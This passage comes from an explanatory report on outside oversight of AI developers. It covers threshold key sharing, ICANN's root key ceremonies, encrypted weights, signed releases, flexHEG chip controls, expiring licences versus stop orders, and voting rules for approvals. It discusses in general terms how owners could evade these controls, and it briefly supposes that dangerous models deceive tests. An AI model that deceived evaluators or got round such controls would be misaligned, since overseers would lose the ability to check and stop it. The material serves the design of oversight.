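A higher threshold makes a key harder to misuse but makes decisions easier to block. If any k of n holders can use the key, misuse takes k corrupt holders and blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 absent ones. If each holder is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the formula for a minority's chance of a majority on a citizen panel also gives the probability of misuse. For a 3-of-5 rule, the chances of exactly three, four and five corrupt holders are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.0086. If each holder is also unavailable with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of a blocked decision is the same, since it also takes three absences.

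| Rule | Probability of misuse | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring all five holders to take part almost rules out misuse, but it blocks two decisions in five even when nobody objects. It also lets any one holder deliberately block every decision, and Shamir warns that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. Where both misuse and paralysis are a concern, he suggests n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed to use the key. With a 3-of-5 key, the holders can lose any two shares and still use the key, while a thief who steals two of the remaining three cannot.

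The number of holders required to use the key should depend on the action. For a release, a high threshold is reasonable because making misuse less likely justifies delaying the developer. If the key is needed to shut something down in an emergency, a missing holder could be a greater danger than misuse, so a lower threshold makes sense.

### Holders who share an employer or a government

The table is valid only if the holders fail independently. Suppose that three of the five work for one company, which can order them to approve, and that the company becomes corrupt with probability 0.1. The other two holders cannot reach the threshold alone, so the probability of misuse is 0.1, nearly twelve times the figure in the table. The three employees can also block every decision by not taking part.

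The rule is weaker even if only two holders share an employer. If those two are always corrupt together, with probability 0.1, and each of the other three is corrupt independently with the same probability, the probability of misuse is 0.1 × 0.271 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.028, which is about three times the probability for five independent holders.

A higher threshold does not help when all the holders live under one government. If there is a 1 percent chance that the government forces everyone to cooperate, the probability of misuse under a 5-of-5 rule rises from 0.00001 to at least 0.01. No employer or government should therefore have power over k holders, who could misuse the key, or over n − k + 1 holders, who could block its use. For a 3-of-5 key, each employer or government should have power over at most two holders. Holders can also be connected in ways less visible than nationality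 or employer. Five holders from five countries may all keep their shares on the same model of device or depend on the same airline routes.

### ICANN's root key

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has faced most of these problems. When someone types a web address, their computer relies on a chain of directories that starts with the root zone, which lists the servers for endings such as .com and .nl. Digital signatures let computers check that an entry is genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on one root signing key. Someone who stole that key could help send people to false sites while the checks still passed.

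According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which governs the arm of ICANN that operates the key, the key is stored whole inside tamper-resistant hardware, so routine use doesn't require reassembling it from shares. Three of seven crypto officers must present their credentials to activate the hardware, and enough of them must stay in the room while it is active. The policy prints the PIN for the officers' cards, 11223344, so security depends on control of the cards. Only the backups use secret sharing. IANA encrypts them with another key and divides that key among seven recovery holders, any five of whom can restore it.

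The two thresholds suit different dangers. If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and the same chance of being unavailable, at least three of the seven officers would be corrupt about 2.6 percent of the time, and too few would be available about 0.018 percent of the time. These figures are reversed for the recovery key, so it is harder to misuse but easier to block, which is sensible for a key needed only after a disaster.

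Corrupt officers would also need help from staff. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) provides for fourteen officers, seven at each of two sites. Each officer keeps the key to a deposit box that holds credentials. The box is inside a safe at the site and opens only with a second key, which the ceremony's administrator holds. One employee knows the combination of that safe, another knows the combination of the safe that holds the hardware, and neither may do both jobs. A routine signing needs at least nine people, three of them officers.

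All the officers and recovery holders come from the internet's technical community. They may not be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that runs the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone, and no contract obliges them to attend. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign prepares the request a month or two before the ceremony that signs it. Verisign therefore chooses the contents, the ICANN affiliate runs the hardware, and outsiders activate it.

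At the ceremony, normally held every three months, staff take the hardware and credentials out of the safes and the officers activate the hardware. The participants check that the request is the one Verisign sent, either by having a Verisign representative read out its hash or by using the software to trace it to the previous request. The hardware signs a set of keys that Verisign will use over the next quarter. Staff then switch it off and seal everything in numbered, tamper-evident bags. Internal witnesses attest that each step followed the script, and outside auditors and guests can watch.

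IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows how much the public can check. For the ceremony in California on 12 August 2026, IANA published the planned script, the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a certificate that two old hardware modules had been destroyed. The logs also cover fallback signatures, in case a key change planned for October had to be postponed or reversed. IANA (2026) reports that the root key's audit for the period to November 2025 was its sixteenth in a row without exceptions. This is good evidence that staff follow the rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules give outsiders enough power.

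### What failed in 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony, a safe failed to open during maintenance. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. The failure had nothing to do with the holders. The ceremony took place on 16 February.

The pandemic was a harder test because it affected all the holders at once. ICANN had chosen people around the world to reduce risk, but they now had to cross closed borders to reach one of two sites, both in the United States. In late March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching the normal quorum. If each of the seven officers independently had a 10% chance of being absent, fewer than three would attend about once in 5,700 ceremonies,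 or once in 1,400 years, yet the danger arose within ten years.

IANA could have gone ahead without the holders' consent. IANA (2020) disclosed that it had designed the sites to work without the minimum number of holders in a disaster, but had not clearly defined when that would apply. It had also drilled open the boxes of two holders who resigned in earlier years. When Davies asked the technical community about the options, Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Damas, one of the holders, wrote that forced entry by staff was the least desirable option but the most likely at that moment. He expected the holders to watch closely and notice anything unusual, since their role is to provide accountability.

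ICANN chose a milder solution, in which four holders transferred their credentials to ICANN employees, who acted for them on 23 April while the holders took part by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that each set of credentials went to a different employee, that ICANN's board approved the plan and that only seven people were in the facility. The ceremony produced enough signatures for nine months so that ICANN would not need to hold another that year.

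The transfer kept the internet's directory working, and the holders agreed to it. But for that ceremony, one employer's staff held four credentials when three were enough, so they could meet the threshold without any outside holder. Normal attendance resumed only in 2022, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The public stream and the holders' attention provided some protection because misuse would have been visible, but they could not have prevented it.

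For an AI oversight body, the emergency procedure therefore matters as much as the threshold. If the developer owns the building, employs the staff and may drill the safe when holders are absent, the outside holders can witness and complain but cannot refuse. The rules should state in advance what counts as an emergency, who outside the developer declares it, and how soon the exception ends. Spare holders near each site would also help. Sites in several countries would reduce dependence on one government. However, Davies points out that every extra site costs money, needs defending, and stands idle for longer between ceremonies, which gives intruders more time.

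### Replacing holders and refreshing shares

Validators and panel members lose their access when their terms end, but a departing key holder may keep a working copy of the share. Suppose all five holders of a 3-of-5 key have been replaced once and every former holder kept a copy. The key still requires three shares, but two people now hold each one, so the chance that at least one of them is corrupt rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The probability of misuse rises about sixfold, from 0.0086 to 0.051.

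Shamir's remedy is to choose a new polynomial with the same secret. The holders can do this without rebuilding the key, by adding to their shares the values of another polynomial whose value at zero is 0. In the example, x + x² gives 2, 6, 12, 3 and 13 modulo 17. Adding these to the old shares produces the new ones, 11, 4, 1, 2 and 7. Holders 1, 3 and 5 still recover the secret, because

4 × 11 + 3 × 1 + 11 × 7 = 124 = 7 × 17 + 5

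If holder 1 left before the change and then combines the old share, 9, with the two new ones, the sum is 116, which gives the wrong answer, 14. So a thief who steals two shares this year and two more after the next refresh has four shares but still cannot find the secret.

Any three old shares still combine to give the secret, 5, because refreshing changes only the shares. At least three of the five holders must therefore destroy their old shares, leaving no more than two. Nobody can prove that they have deleted a number, so it is safer to keep shares on hardware that does not allow copying. If three old shares may already have leaked, refreshing is useless and the holders need a new key. With separate signatures, none of this is necessary because an administrator only has to remove the departing holder's key from the accepted list.

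ICANN relies mainly on physical controls. When a crypto officer leaves, the credentials stay at the site, and staff change the lock on the deposit box or give the successor another box, so the old key no longer gives access to them. A departing recovery holder hands over the same share in its sealed bag, and the successor checks the seal. This is weaker than a refresh, because a skilled thief who copied the card without disturbing the bag would still have a valid share. Recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. IANA can issue new shares to everyone, but its procedure requires all seven holders to attend. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists a reissue of the recovery cards in April 2024, on the day two holders were replaced.

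Replacing the root key itself takes much longer, because computers worldwide must be updated to trust the new one. ICANN changed it in 2018 and planned to do so every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule and IANA had to retire a replacement generated in 2023. The next change came on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the switch went as planned, that ICANN was assessing reports of affected systems, and that the old key will be revoked in January 2027. An oversight body with fewer machines to update could replace its key faster, but it should rehearse the change before a leak makes one necessary.

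## What shared keys could control in AI systems

A divided key helps oversight only if some part of an AI system cannot work without it. Such a key could be required to read a model's stored weights, run a new release, change the instructions that govern a model, or change the rules that AI chips enforce. All four uses are proposals, although researchers have built parts of them.

| What the key controls | Who could hold the shares | What too few holders cannot do | What the hardware must do |
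|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The developer and outside custodians | Decrypt the weights | Hide the weights and the key from staff while the model runs |
| A release | The developer, a public authority and other outsiders | Make the servers run a new version | Start only with approved system software and reveal tampering |
| Governing instructions | The developer and delegates of a citizen panel | Change the text the servers load | Load only signed instructions |
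| Chip rules | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | Install new rules | Resist physical tampering or reveal it |

### Decrypting stored weights

A developer could store a model's weights only in encrypted form and divide the decryption key among several holders. Someone who copied the file would get nothing usable, and no employee acting alone could move a readable copy to another machine. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for encrypted weights and a working proof of concept. It assumes that a trustworthy service manages the keys but leaves open how to protect that service. Shared custody could fill this gap by replacing the single trusted service with several custodians.

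A developer is unlikely to let outsiders decrypt its model weights, its most valuable property, without its consent. It could encrypt the weights twice, once with its own key and once with a key split among five outsiders, any three of whom could use it together. Reading the weights would then require both the developer and three of the outsiders.

Someone still has to deliver the key to the machine that runs the model. *HE-OFT* (2026), a prototype in which several parties jointly adapt a model without pooling their data, uses a method that could help. The holders can convert data encrypted under their shared key so that one chosen recipient can decrypt it, without anyone assembling the shared key. The mathematics works for any threshold of two or more holders, but the software needs every holder to take part, so one absence blocks decryption.

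The machine must also keep the weights hidden from the people who operate it. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with the company Mithril Security in which an AI custodian lends a model to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on their own computers, in a protected area of an Intel processor, and can use it but cannot read its weights. The custodian receives reliable usage figures and can switch the model off. The demonstration had one custodian and no shared key. It ran on ordinary processors, which were too slow for large models, and it still needed protection against certain hardware attacks.

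Developers' own security plans serve a different purpose from shared keys. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that promises stronger access controls on its weights once its models become proficient at certain dangerous tasks. Such controls can stop a thief or a rogue employee, but not the company's management, which an outside key holder would be there to stop.

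### Signing a release

For a release, holders do not need to decrypt anything. They sign a hash of the files, and the servers run only what carries enough signatures. The process could have four steps:

1. The developer assembles the exact package it wants to release, including the weights, the safeguards and the software around the model, and calculates its hash.
2. Validators test that package and put the hash in their report.
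3. Each holder checks that the hashes match and that the required approvals are present, then signs.
4. The servers check the signatures before they load the package.

The developer usually owns or rents the servers, so it could replace the software that checks the signatures. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by letting a chip start only with approved system software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers secure boot necessary for the verification methods it examines, and requires that nobody can disable secure boot without leaving traces. If the hardware can reveal tampering but not prevent it, inspectors have to visit at random.

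Requiring signatures to release a model would not affect its training or a company's internal use of it, where the incidents of summer 2026 began. Key holders could also be required to approve large training runs before they start. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists for requiring key holders' approval before training starts. It lists unanswered questions about how to manage the keys, who selects the key holders, what happens when one does not respond, and how much approvals would delay training.

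Delay is a problem for releases too. Every change to the package changes its hash, so a developer that finds a security flaw on a Saturday would need new signatures before releasing a fix. Requiring fewer signatures for narrowly defined repairs would help, provided that a validator checks afterwards that each repair stayed within the definition.

### Changing the governing instructions

Written instructions influence a model through a constitution, which shapes its behaviour during training, and a system prompt, which it receives with each conversation. Servers could be configured to load only system prompts that carry enough signatures. Written instructions are the easiest of the four objects for ordinary people to judge, since a key holder can read the whole text and compare it with the previous version. Delegates of a citizen panel that had written the principles could hold some of the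 keys. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have needed outside signatures before it replaced its constitution in January 2026.

A signed constitution proves only that the key holders approved the text. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think hardware could in principle verify whether a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution, but they regard the method as an open problem. Even a model trained on the approved text may not follow it, so validators would still have to test its behaviour.

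### FlexHEG: rules that AI chips enforce

Petrie and colleagues want to build the controls into AI chips. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add a guarantee processor that checks how someone uses the chip and a secure enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The concept comes from David Dalrymple, a co-author, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it. It is meant mainly for rival states that might accept limits on AI if they could verify each other's compliance, but that have no inspector they all trust.

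#### The enclosure and the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough for checking how a chip has been used. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, and erases the secret keys or permanently disables the chip when they detect a break. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner who no longer cared about discovery could otherwise open the enclosure and use the chip freely.

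Manufacturers have made such enclosures for small security devices for decades, but AI chips are harder to enclose. One of Nvidia's chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure must let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one around a single chip, but technicians would have to open it more often for repairs. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available in 2025.

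The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It would be small and open source, so that rival states could examine its design and check randomly chosen processors against it. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card, which connects chips to one another. The card can observe and encrypt the data that chips exchange, and a company other than the chip's manufacturer can make it.

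One rule could limit the total computation used to produce a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the chips that contributed to its data and the number of calculations each one did. The list travels with the data, and the receiving processor compares it with its own list and keeps the higher figure for each chip. If chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. A single running total would count A's work twice and give 5,000. For a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes. If the total passed the limit, the processors could block further work on the model.

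#### Updating the rules

The rules have to change as AI does, so the guarantee processor must accept new software without letting the chip's owner remove the restrictions. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for this in the form of a short program:

1. The processor calculates the hash of the new software.
2. It ignores any signature from someone who is not on its list of authorised signers, and any further signature from a holder it has already counted.
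3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that holder's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted valid signatures from k different holders, and otherwise rejects it.

Suppose a 3-of-5 rule requires at least three of five key holders to sign an update. If an update arrives with two signatures from holder 1, one from holder 2 and one from someone who isn't a holder, the processor rejects it because only two holders signed. The holders sign separately, so nobody has to divide a key.

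*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested similar counting in software that governs when AI agents stop. The software rejected requests with too few signatures. Across 1,000 events, it also never wrongly accepted a request when one holder's key was used twice or came with a forged second signature. This is useful evidence that the counting works, but the experiment did not cover the harder parts, such as protected hardware and holders who are misled into signing.

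Different changes could need different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. If every update needs three of five signatures, three holders could remove the other two and run the system alone. Changes to the list should need more signatures than any other update, ideally including those of anyone being removed.

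An owner who dislikes a new rule could choose not to install it. Petrie and Aarne would prevent this with licences that expire and state the oldest software version still allowed. If the licence runs out, or the installed version is too old, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. The licence can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.

#### Who would set the rules

The same hardware could serve different authorities. The chip's owner could set the rules and use the processor only to prove claims to others, such as that no training run has exceeded a certain size. An owner could also accept a rule that it cannot cancel for a fixed period, which would let two competitors bind themselves at the same time. A government could go further and require a licence for large training runs, or for any use of the chip.

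*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that a few major states or blocs act as approvers. All of them would have to sign each new set of rules, which would last for perhaps three months. If they could not agree on the next set, a majority could extend the current one. With five approvers, any one could block a new rule, but the existing rules would lapse only if at least three refused to extend them.

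Aarne and Petrie also consider giving every member state votes and accepting any update that receives k of the n votes. This would make rules easier to pass, but a majority could use an update against one country, for instance by slowing down the type of chip that country mostly uses. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

### What people have built so far

FlexHEG is still mostly a design. One prototype measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail, which can indicate what kind of work the chip is doing. Another project has used existing protected hardware to test a model without showing the weights to the tester or the test to the developer. Many chips already have secure boot, and some also prevent a return to older software. The update procedure and the count of calculations exist only as designs.

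Engineers have yet to solve several harder problems: designing an enclosure that suits hot AI chips, reliably recording what thousands of chips do together, and writing software that can tell from the record whether someone has broken a rule. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit existing machines easily. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 months of concerted work for convincing prototypes. If manufacturers had to build flexHEG into new chips, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace the old ones in advanced AI development. Petrie and Aarne's goal of being ready for large-scale use by 2027 now looks unattainable.

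Simpler equipment might be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check what goes into and out of a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. It suggests that a single server or rack on each side would be enough for a realistic demonstration. This could give key holders better evidence of what happened, but it would not by itself give them anything to withhold.

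None of these prototypes gives outsiders a share in the key to a frontier developer's model. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. An outsider who could withhold a necessary signature would have that power.

### Keys to continue and keys to stop

A key to continue keeps a system running only as long as the holders renew their permission. A key to stop lets the system run until enough holders order it to halt. Both can use the same 3-of-5 rule, but if the holders do nothing, the first system stops and the second keeps running.

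| What happens | Key to continue | Key to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Enough holders sign | The system runs until the next expiry date | The system halts, if the order arrives |
| The holders are silent | The system halts at expiry | The system keeps running |
| The owner blocks messages | The system halts at expiry | The system keeps running |
| Main danger | An accidental shutdown | A stop that never takes effect |

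Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it. The owner could block an order to stop, but the chip would still shut down if its licence wasn't renewed. A borrower could also block the Future of Life Institute's off switch if it relied on a message to the borrower's computers.

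The price of this reliability is delay. If holders discover a danger the day after renewing a three-month licence, the chip can run for almost three more months. A shorter licence would let them stop it sooner but would create more occasions for an accidental lapse. A 3-of-5 rule blocks about 0.86 percent of decisions if each holder is independently unavailable a tenth of the time. If renewals are also independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

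1 − (1 − 0.00856)^r

where r is the number of renewals. It is about 3 percent with quarterly licences, 10 percent with monthly ones and 36 percent with weekly ones.

These figures assume that the holders get only one chance at each renewal. They could start each renewal well before the expiry date, which would leave time to find a missing holder or bring in a substitute. But they should not sign many licences in advance. If they signed nine months of licences at once, as ICANN did with its signatures during the pandemic, they could not stop the system for nine months.

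An oversight body could use both kinds of key. A stop order would work within minutes at a developer that cooperates, and the licence would eventually stop one that does not. The order could require only two of five signatures, since a mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than the harm from a missed one. Holders should state their refusals openly, because a missing signature could otherwise mean either an objection or a lost card. A signature is easy to prove, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving someone did not sign would take evidence from every device containing that person's key.

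Destroying the shares is a more drastic way to stop a model. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an internet forum, would keep a model encrypted even while it runs. Anonymous custodians would each hold a share of the key needed to communicate with it. If the model behaved badly, the custodians would destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable, which means three shares under a 3-of-5 rule. After a false alarm, the developer would lose the model permanently, whereas an expired licence can be renewed. One reader objected that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing.

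### Three limits of key custody

Key holders cannot control a readable copy of the weights that exists elsewhere, such as one the developer published or a thief took. FlexHEG would guard against such copies by letting weights leave a protected chip only in encrypted form, for use on other approved chips. It could not control older chips that lack the enclosure, or small groups of chips, which somebody will always have. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the most advanced models, which need the most computing power.

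*OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, proposes models that anyone can download but that work properly only with the owner's authorisation. The version built so far can only detect and punish unauthorised use after it happens. The owner trains secret questions and answers into each copy of a model, and users deposit money before they receive one. If an unauthorised service gives one of the secret answers, the owner can identify the copy, and the user who received it can lose the deposit. This may protect the owner's income, but it would not stop someone willing to lose the money. Several of the authors belong to the Sentient Foundation, which promotes the scheme.

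Weights also have to be usable where the model runs. Encrypting the file, as CryptoTensors does, protects it in storage and on the way to the machine, but ordinary chips can calculate only with the decrypted numbers. Protected hardware can keep those numbers from the machine's operator. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this as practical now for smaller models, but says the largest ones still need better protection around the graphics processors that do most of the computation. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the need for decryption, and HE-OFT shows that this can work for adapting a model. For running an advanced model, the forum proposal itself predicts that its approach would require too much computation to be competitive.

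The last limit is that holders can approve only what they can verify. A matching hash proves that a package is the one the validators tested, but not that it is safe. Chips cannot determine this either. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. A holder's signature should therefore confirm facts the holder can check, such as that two named validators have reported on this version and that the citizen panel has approved it. It should not certify that the model is safe, because the holder does not know that.

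### Political objections

Whoever can shut down dangerous AI can also stop a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign competitor from using AI. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government which issues licences for individual chips would gain substantial power over their users and might abuse it. They suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that no government could shut down a company unless all the others also refused it a licence. This would protect users well, but it would also let one permissive state keep a dangerous project running. If a chip instead needed a licence from every state, any one of them could stop a project, for good reasons or bad. No threshold fully protects against both unjustified shutdowns and dangerous projects.

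Limiting the controls to specialised AI chips, rather than personal devices, would reduce the opportunities for abuse. Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments will want to control AI anyway if they come to see it as equal in danger to nuclear technology, and that flexHEG would be more private and more international than the alternatives. This is a reasonable argument for choosing flexHEG over more intrusive inspections. It is a weaker argument for installing an off switch before governments see AI as that dangerous, because a later government could use the switch for purposes nobody had agreed to.

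A second group of critics might worry more about the key holders than about governments in general. Key holders could threaten to let everyone's licences expire unless they get something in return. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's chips. Letting a majority extend the current rules would limit such blackmail. But if the required majority is too small, a few states could keep using old rules after everybody had agreed on stricter ones.

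Another safeguard would be a basic set of permitted uses that no later update could remove, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a "bill of rights". A chip whose licence had expired could still do small calculations, for example, or run models that the approvers had already accepted. But nobody could force owners to fix a mistake in these permanent rules, and a model that seemed harmless at first might turn out to be dangerous.

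These problems lead Aarne and Petrie to doubt the most ambitious version of their own proposal. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, because if one state cheated, the others could respond immediately without first having to remove the restrictions on their own chips. Verification also gives governments little power they do not already have. But it would not physically stop anyone, so it would suit an agreement between states better than an oversight body that needs the authority to stop a company.

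Other proposals would affect the whole industry at once. According to a summary by Coinlive, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) called for a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would combine the pause with legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI. A pause that affects everyone is harder to use against a single opponent than a licence for a particular chip, but it interrupts far more harmless work.

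The third objection is that this interruption could itself cause an emergency if hospitals or power companies depend on AI when the holders fail to renew a licence. Aarne and Petrie propose separating the chips that developers use for research from those that provide services. If the holders failed to agree, new development would halt, but models already approved would stay in use. This is a sensible default for a body that mainly controls training and releases, but it gives no protection when the danger comes from an approved model. The holders would also need a way to withdraw that one model, and important services would need a replacement ready before they did.

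## How the separate approvals combine into one decision

An oversight body needs a rule for combining the answers of its validators, citizen panel and key holders into one decision about a release. Under any rule, the body may approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Nobody outside a developer can yet stop a release, so the evidence on which rule to choose comes from economic theory, the mathematics of juries and experiments with AI models.

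### Every approval, any approval or a majority

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies organisations in which several people screen the same projects. Each screener sometimes approves a bad project or rejects a good one, and the organisation accepts a project if at least k of its n screeners approve it. If the screeners decide independently, the chance that at least k approve has the same formula as the chance that a minority ends up with a majority on a citizen panel.

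Suppose three independent bodies examine a release, and each passes a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and rejects a safe one with probability 0.1. If all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and a safe one is rejected with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If two approvals are enough, a dangerous model gets through with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, and a safe one is rejected with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

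| Approvals needed | A dangerous model passes | A safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.271 |

Requiring the third approval stops another 96 of every 1,000 dangerous models but also another 243 of every 1,000 safe ones. If one model in 50 is dangerous, the third approval is worth having only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 124 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. A model that could help someone start an epidemic might well do that much harm, but a faulty writing assistant would not. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that an organisation should require more approvals when the mix of projects is worse. A simple majority is best when both kinds of error are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even on average.

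An earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), says that the conditions favouring organisations that need only one approval "appear to be more plausible". This judgement is about economic projects in general, so it does not easily apply to AI releases that could end in catastrophe. It is still a good reason not to require every approval for every small change.

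If the bodies examine a model one after another and stop at the first refusal, a dangerous model in the example needs only 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 examinations on average, and a safe one needs 2.71. Working in sequence therefore saves effort, but Sah and Stiglitz point out that it can also add delay. Some of this delay is unavoidable in AI oversight, because a citizen panel has to wait for the validators' findings.

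### When the bodies share their evidence

The figures in the table hold only if the three bodies make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time all three follow the same flawed evidence and act as one. Under the all-three rule, a dangerous model then passes with probability

0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104

which is thirteen times as high as before. It is also exactly the figure for a two-of-three rule with independent bodies. If the bodies share evidence just as often when the model is safe, the all-three rule rejects 18.6 percent of safe models, while the two-of-three rule with independent evidence rejects only 2.8 percent. In this example, an authority that obtained separate evidence could drop one of the three approvals and lose no protection. Separate sources of evidence matter as much as separate votes.

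The French mathematician Condorcet made the same assumption in his 1785 argument for large groups. He proved that if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If each member is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time in a group of three and about 2 percent of the time in a group of nine.

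The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says the idea that huge groups are infallible is untenable. A secret ballot keeps one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the voters' errors independent, because the voters may have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot, noisy room.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that a jury of any size can be no more reliable than the probability that the evidence points the right way. In the paper's example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and adding jurors does not help because they all see the same hair. Suppose that the evidence makes one dangerous AI model in ten look safe, and that each of nine panel members reads the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time. The majority recognises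 a dangerous model with probability 0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.884, where the second term covers cases in which the majority misreads misleading evidence and is right by luck. Increasing the panel to a thousand members would raise this probability only to 0.9.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors in AI judges. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a program was correct. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority brought almost no improvement. Models from different families also tended to fail on the same cases, with an average correlation of about 0.6. The results are limited to these models and tasks, but METR and others already use AI agents to read large volumes of logs, and two validators that use the same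 agent could overlook the same entry.

Li and Hai also tested how much a better voting rule could help. On their scale, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of approvals required according to how serious each error was reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors as well reduced it to 50.77. So most of the gain came from deciding which mistake was worse, and an oversight body can do that without measuring correlations.

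They also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. Suppose that the three bodies err independently on safe models but vote as a single body on 70 percent of dangerous ones, perhaps because dangerous models are better at deceiving tests. A unanimous approval is then 5.1 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, but a two-to-one approval is 8.4 times as likely. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule with a similar logic, under which the accused went free if every judge voted guilty. The reasoning was that if nobody on the court found anything to say for the defence, the court had stopped looking.

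To guard against shared errors, an oversight body should have at least one validator collect its own data instead of relying on the developer's logs, and should not let two validators see each other's results until both have filed them.

### Separate questions

The design needs approval from the validators, the citizen panel and the key holders because each group answers a different question. The validators test what the model does, the panel judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the key holders check whether everyone followed the procedure. A majority vote among the three groups would therefore make little sense, even if their evidence were independent. If two approvals were enough, the panel and the key holders could outvote validators who had not finished their tests. Each group can still use a majority or another threshold to reach its own decision.

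Sah and Stiglitz consider committees made up of subcommittees that must all approve. With the error rates from the example, three groups of three, each deciding by majority, would together pass 0.1 percent of dangerous models and reject 8.2 percent of safe ones. If all nine reviewers voted together and seven had to approve, they would pass 0.03 percent of dangerous models and reject 5.3 percent of safe ones. The only reason to divide reviewers into groups is therefore that each group does a different job.

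The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jury theorems apply only when a decision is correct or incorrect by some outside standard, so they also suit some of these jobs better than others. There is a correct answer to whether a model exceeds a set limit, but people disagree about whether there is one to how much risk a society should accept. That is a further reason to set the limit before anyone knows which model it will affect.

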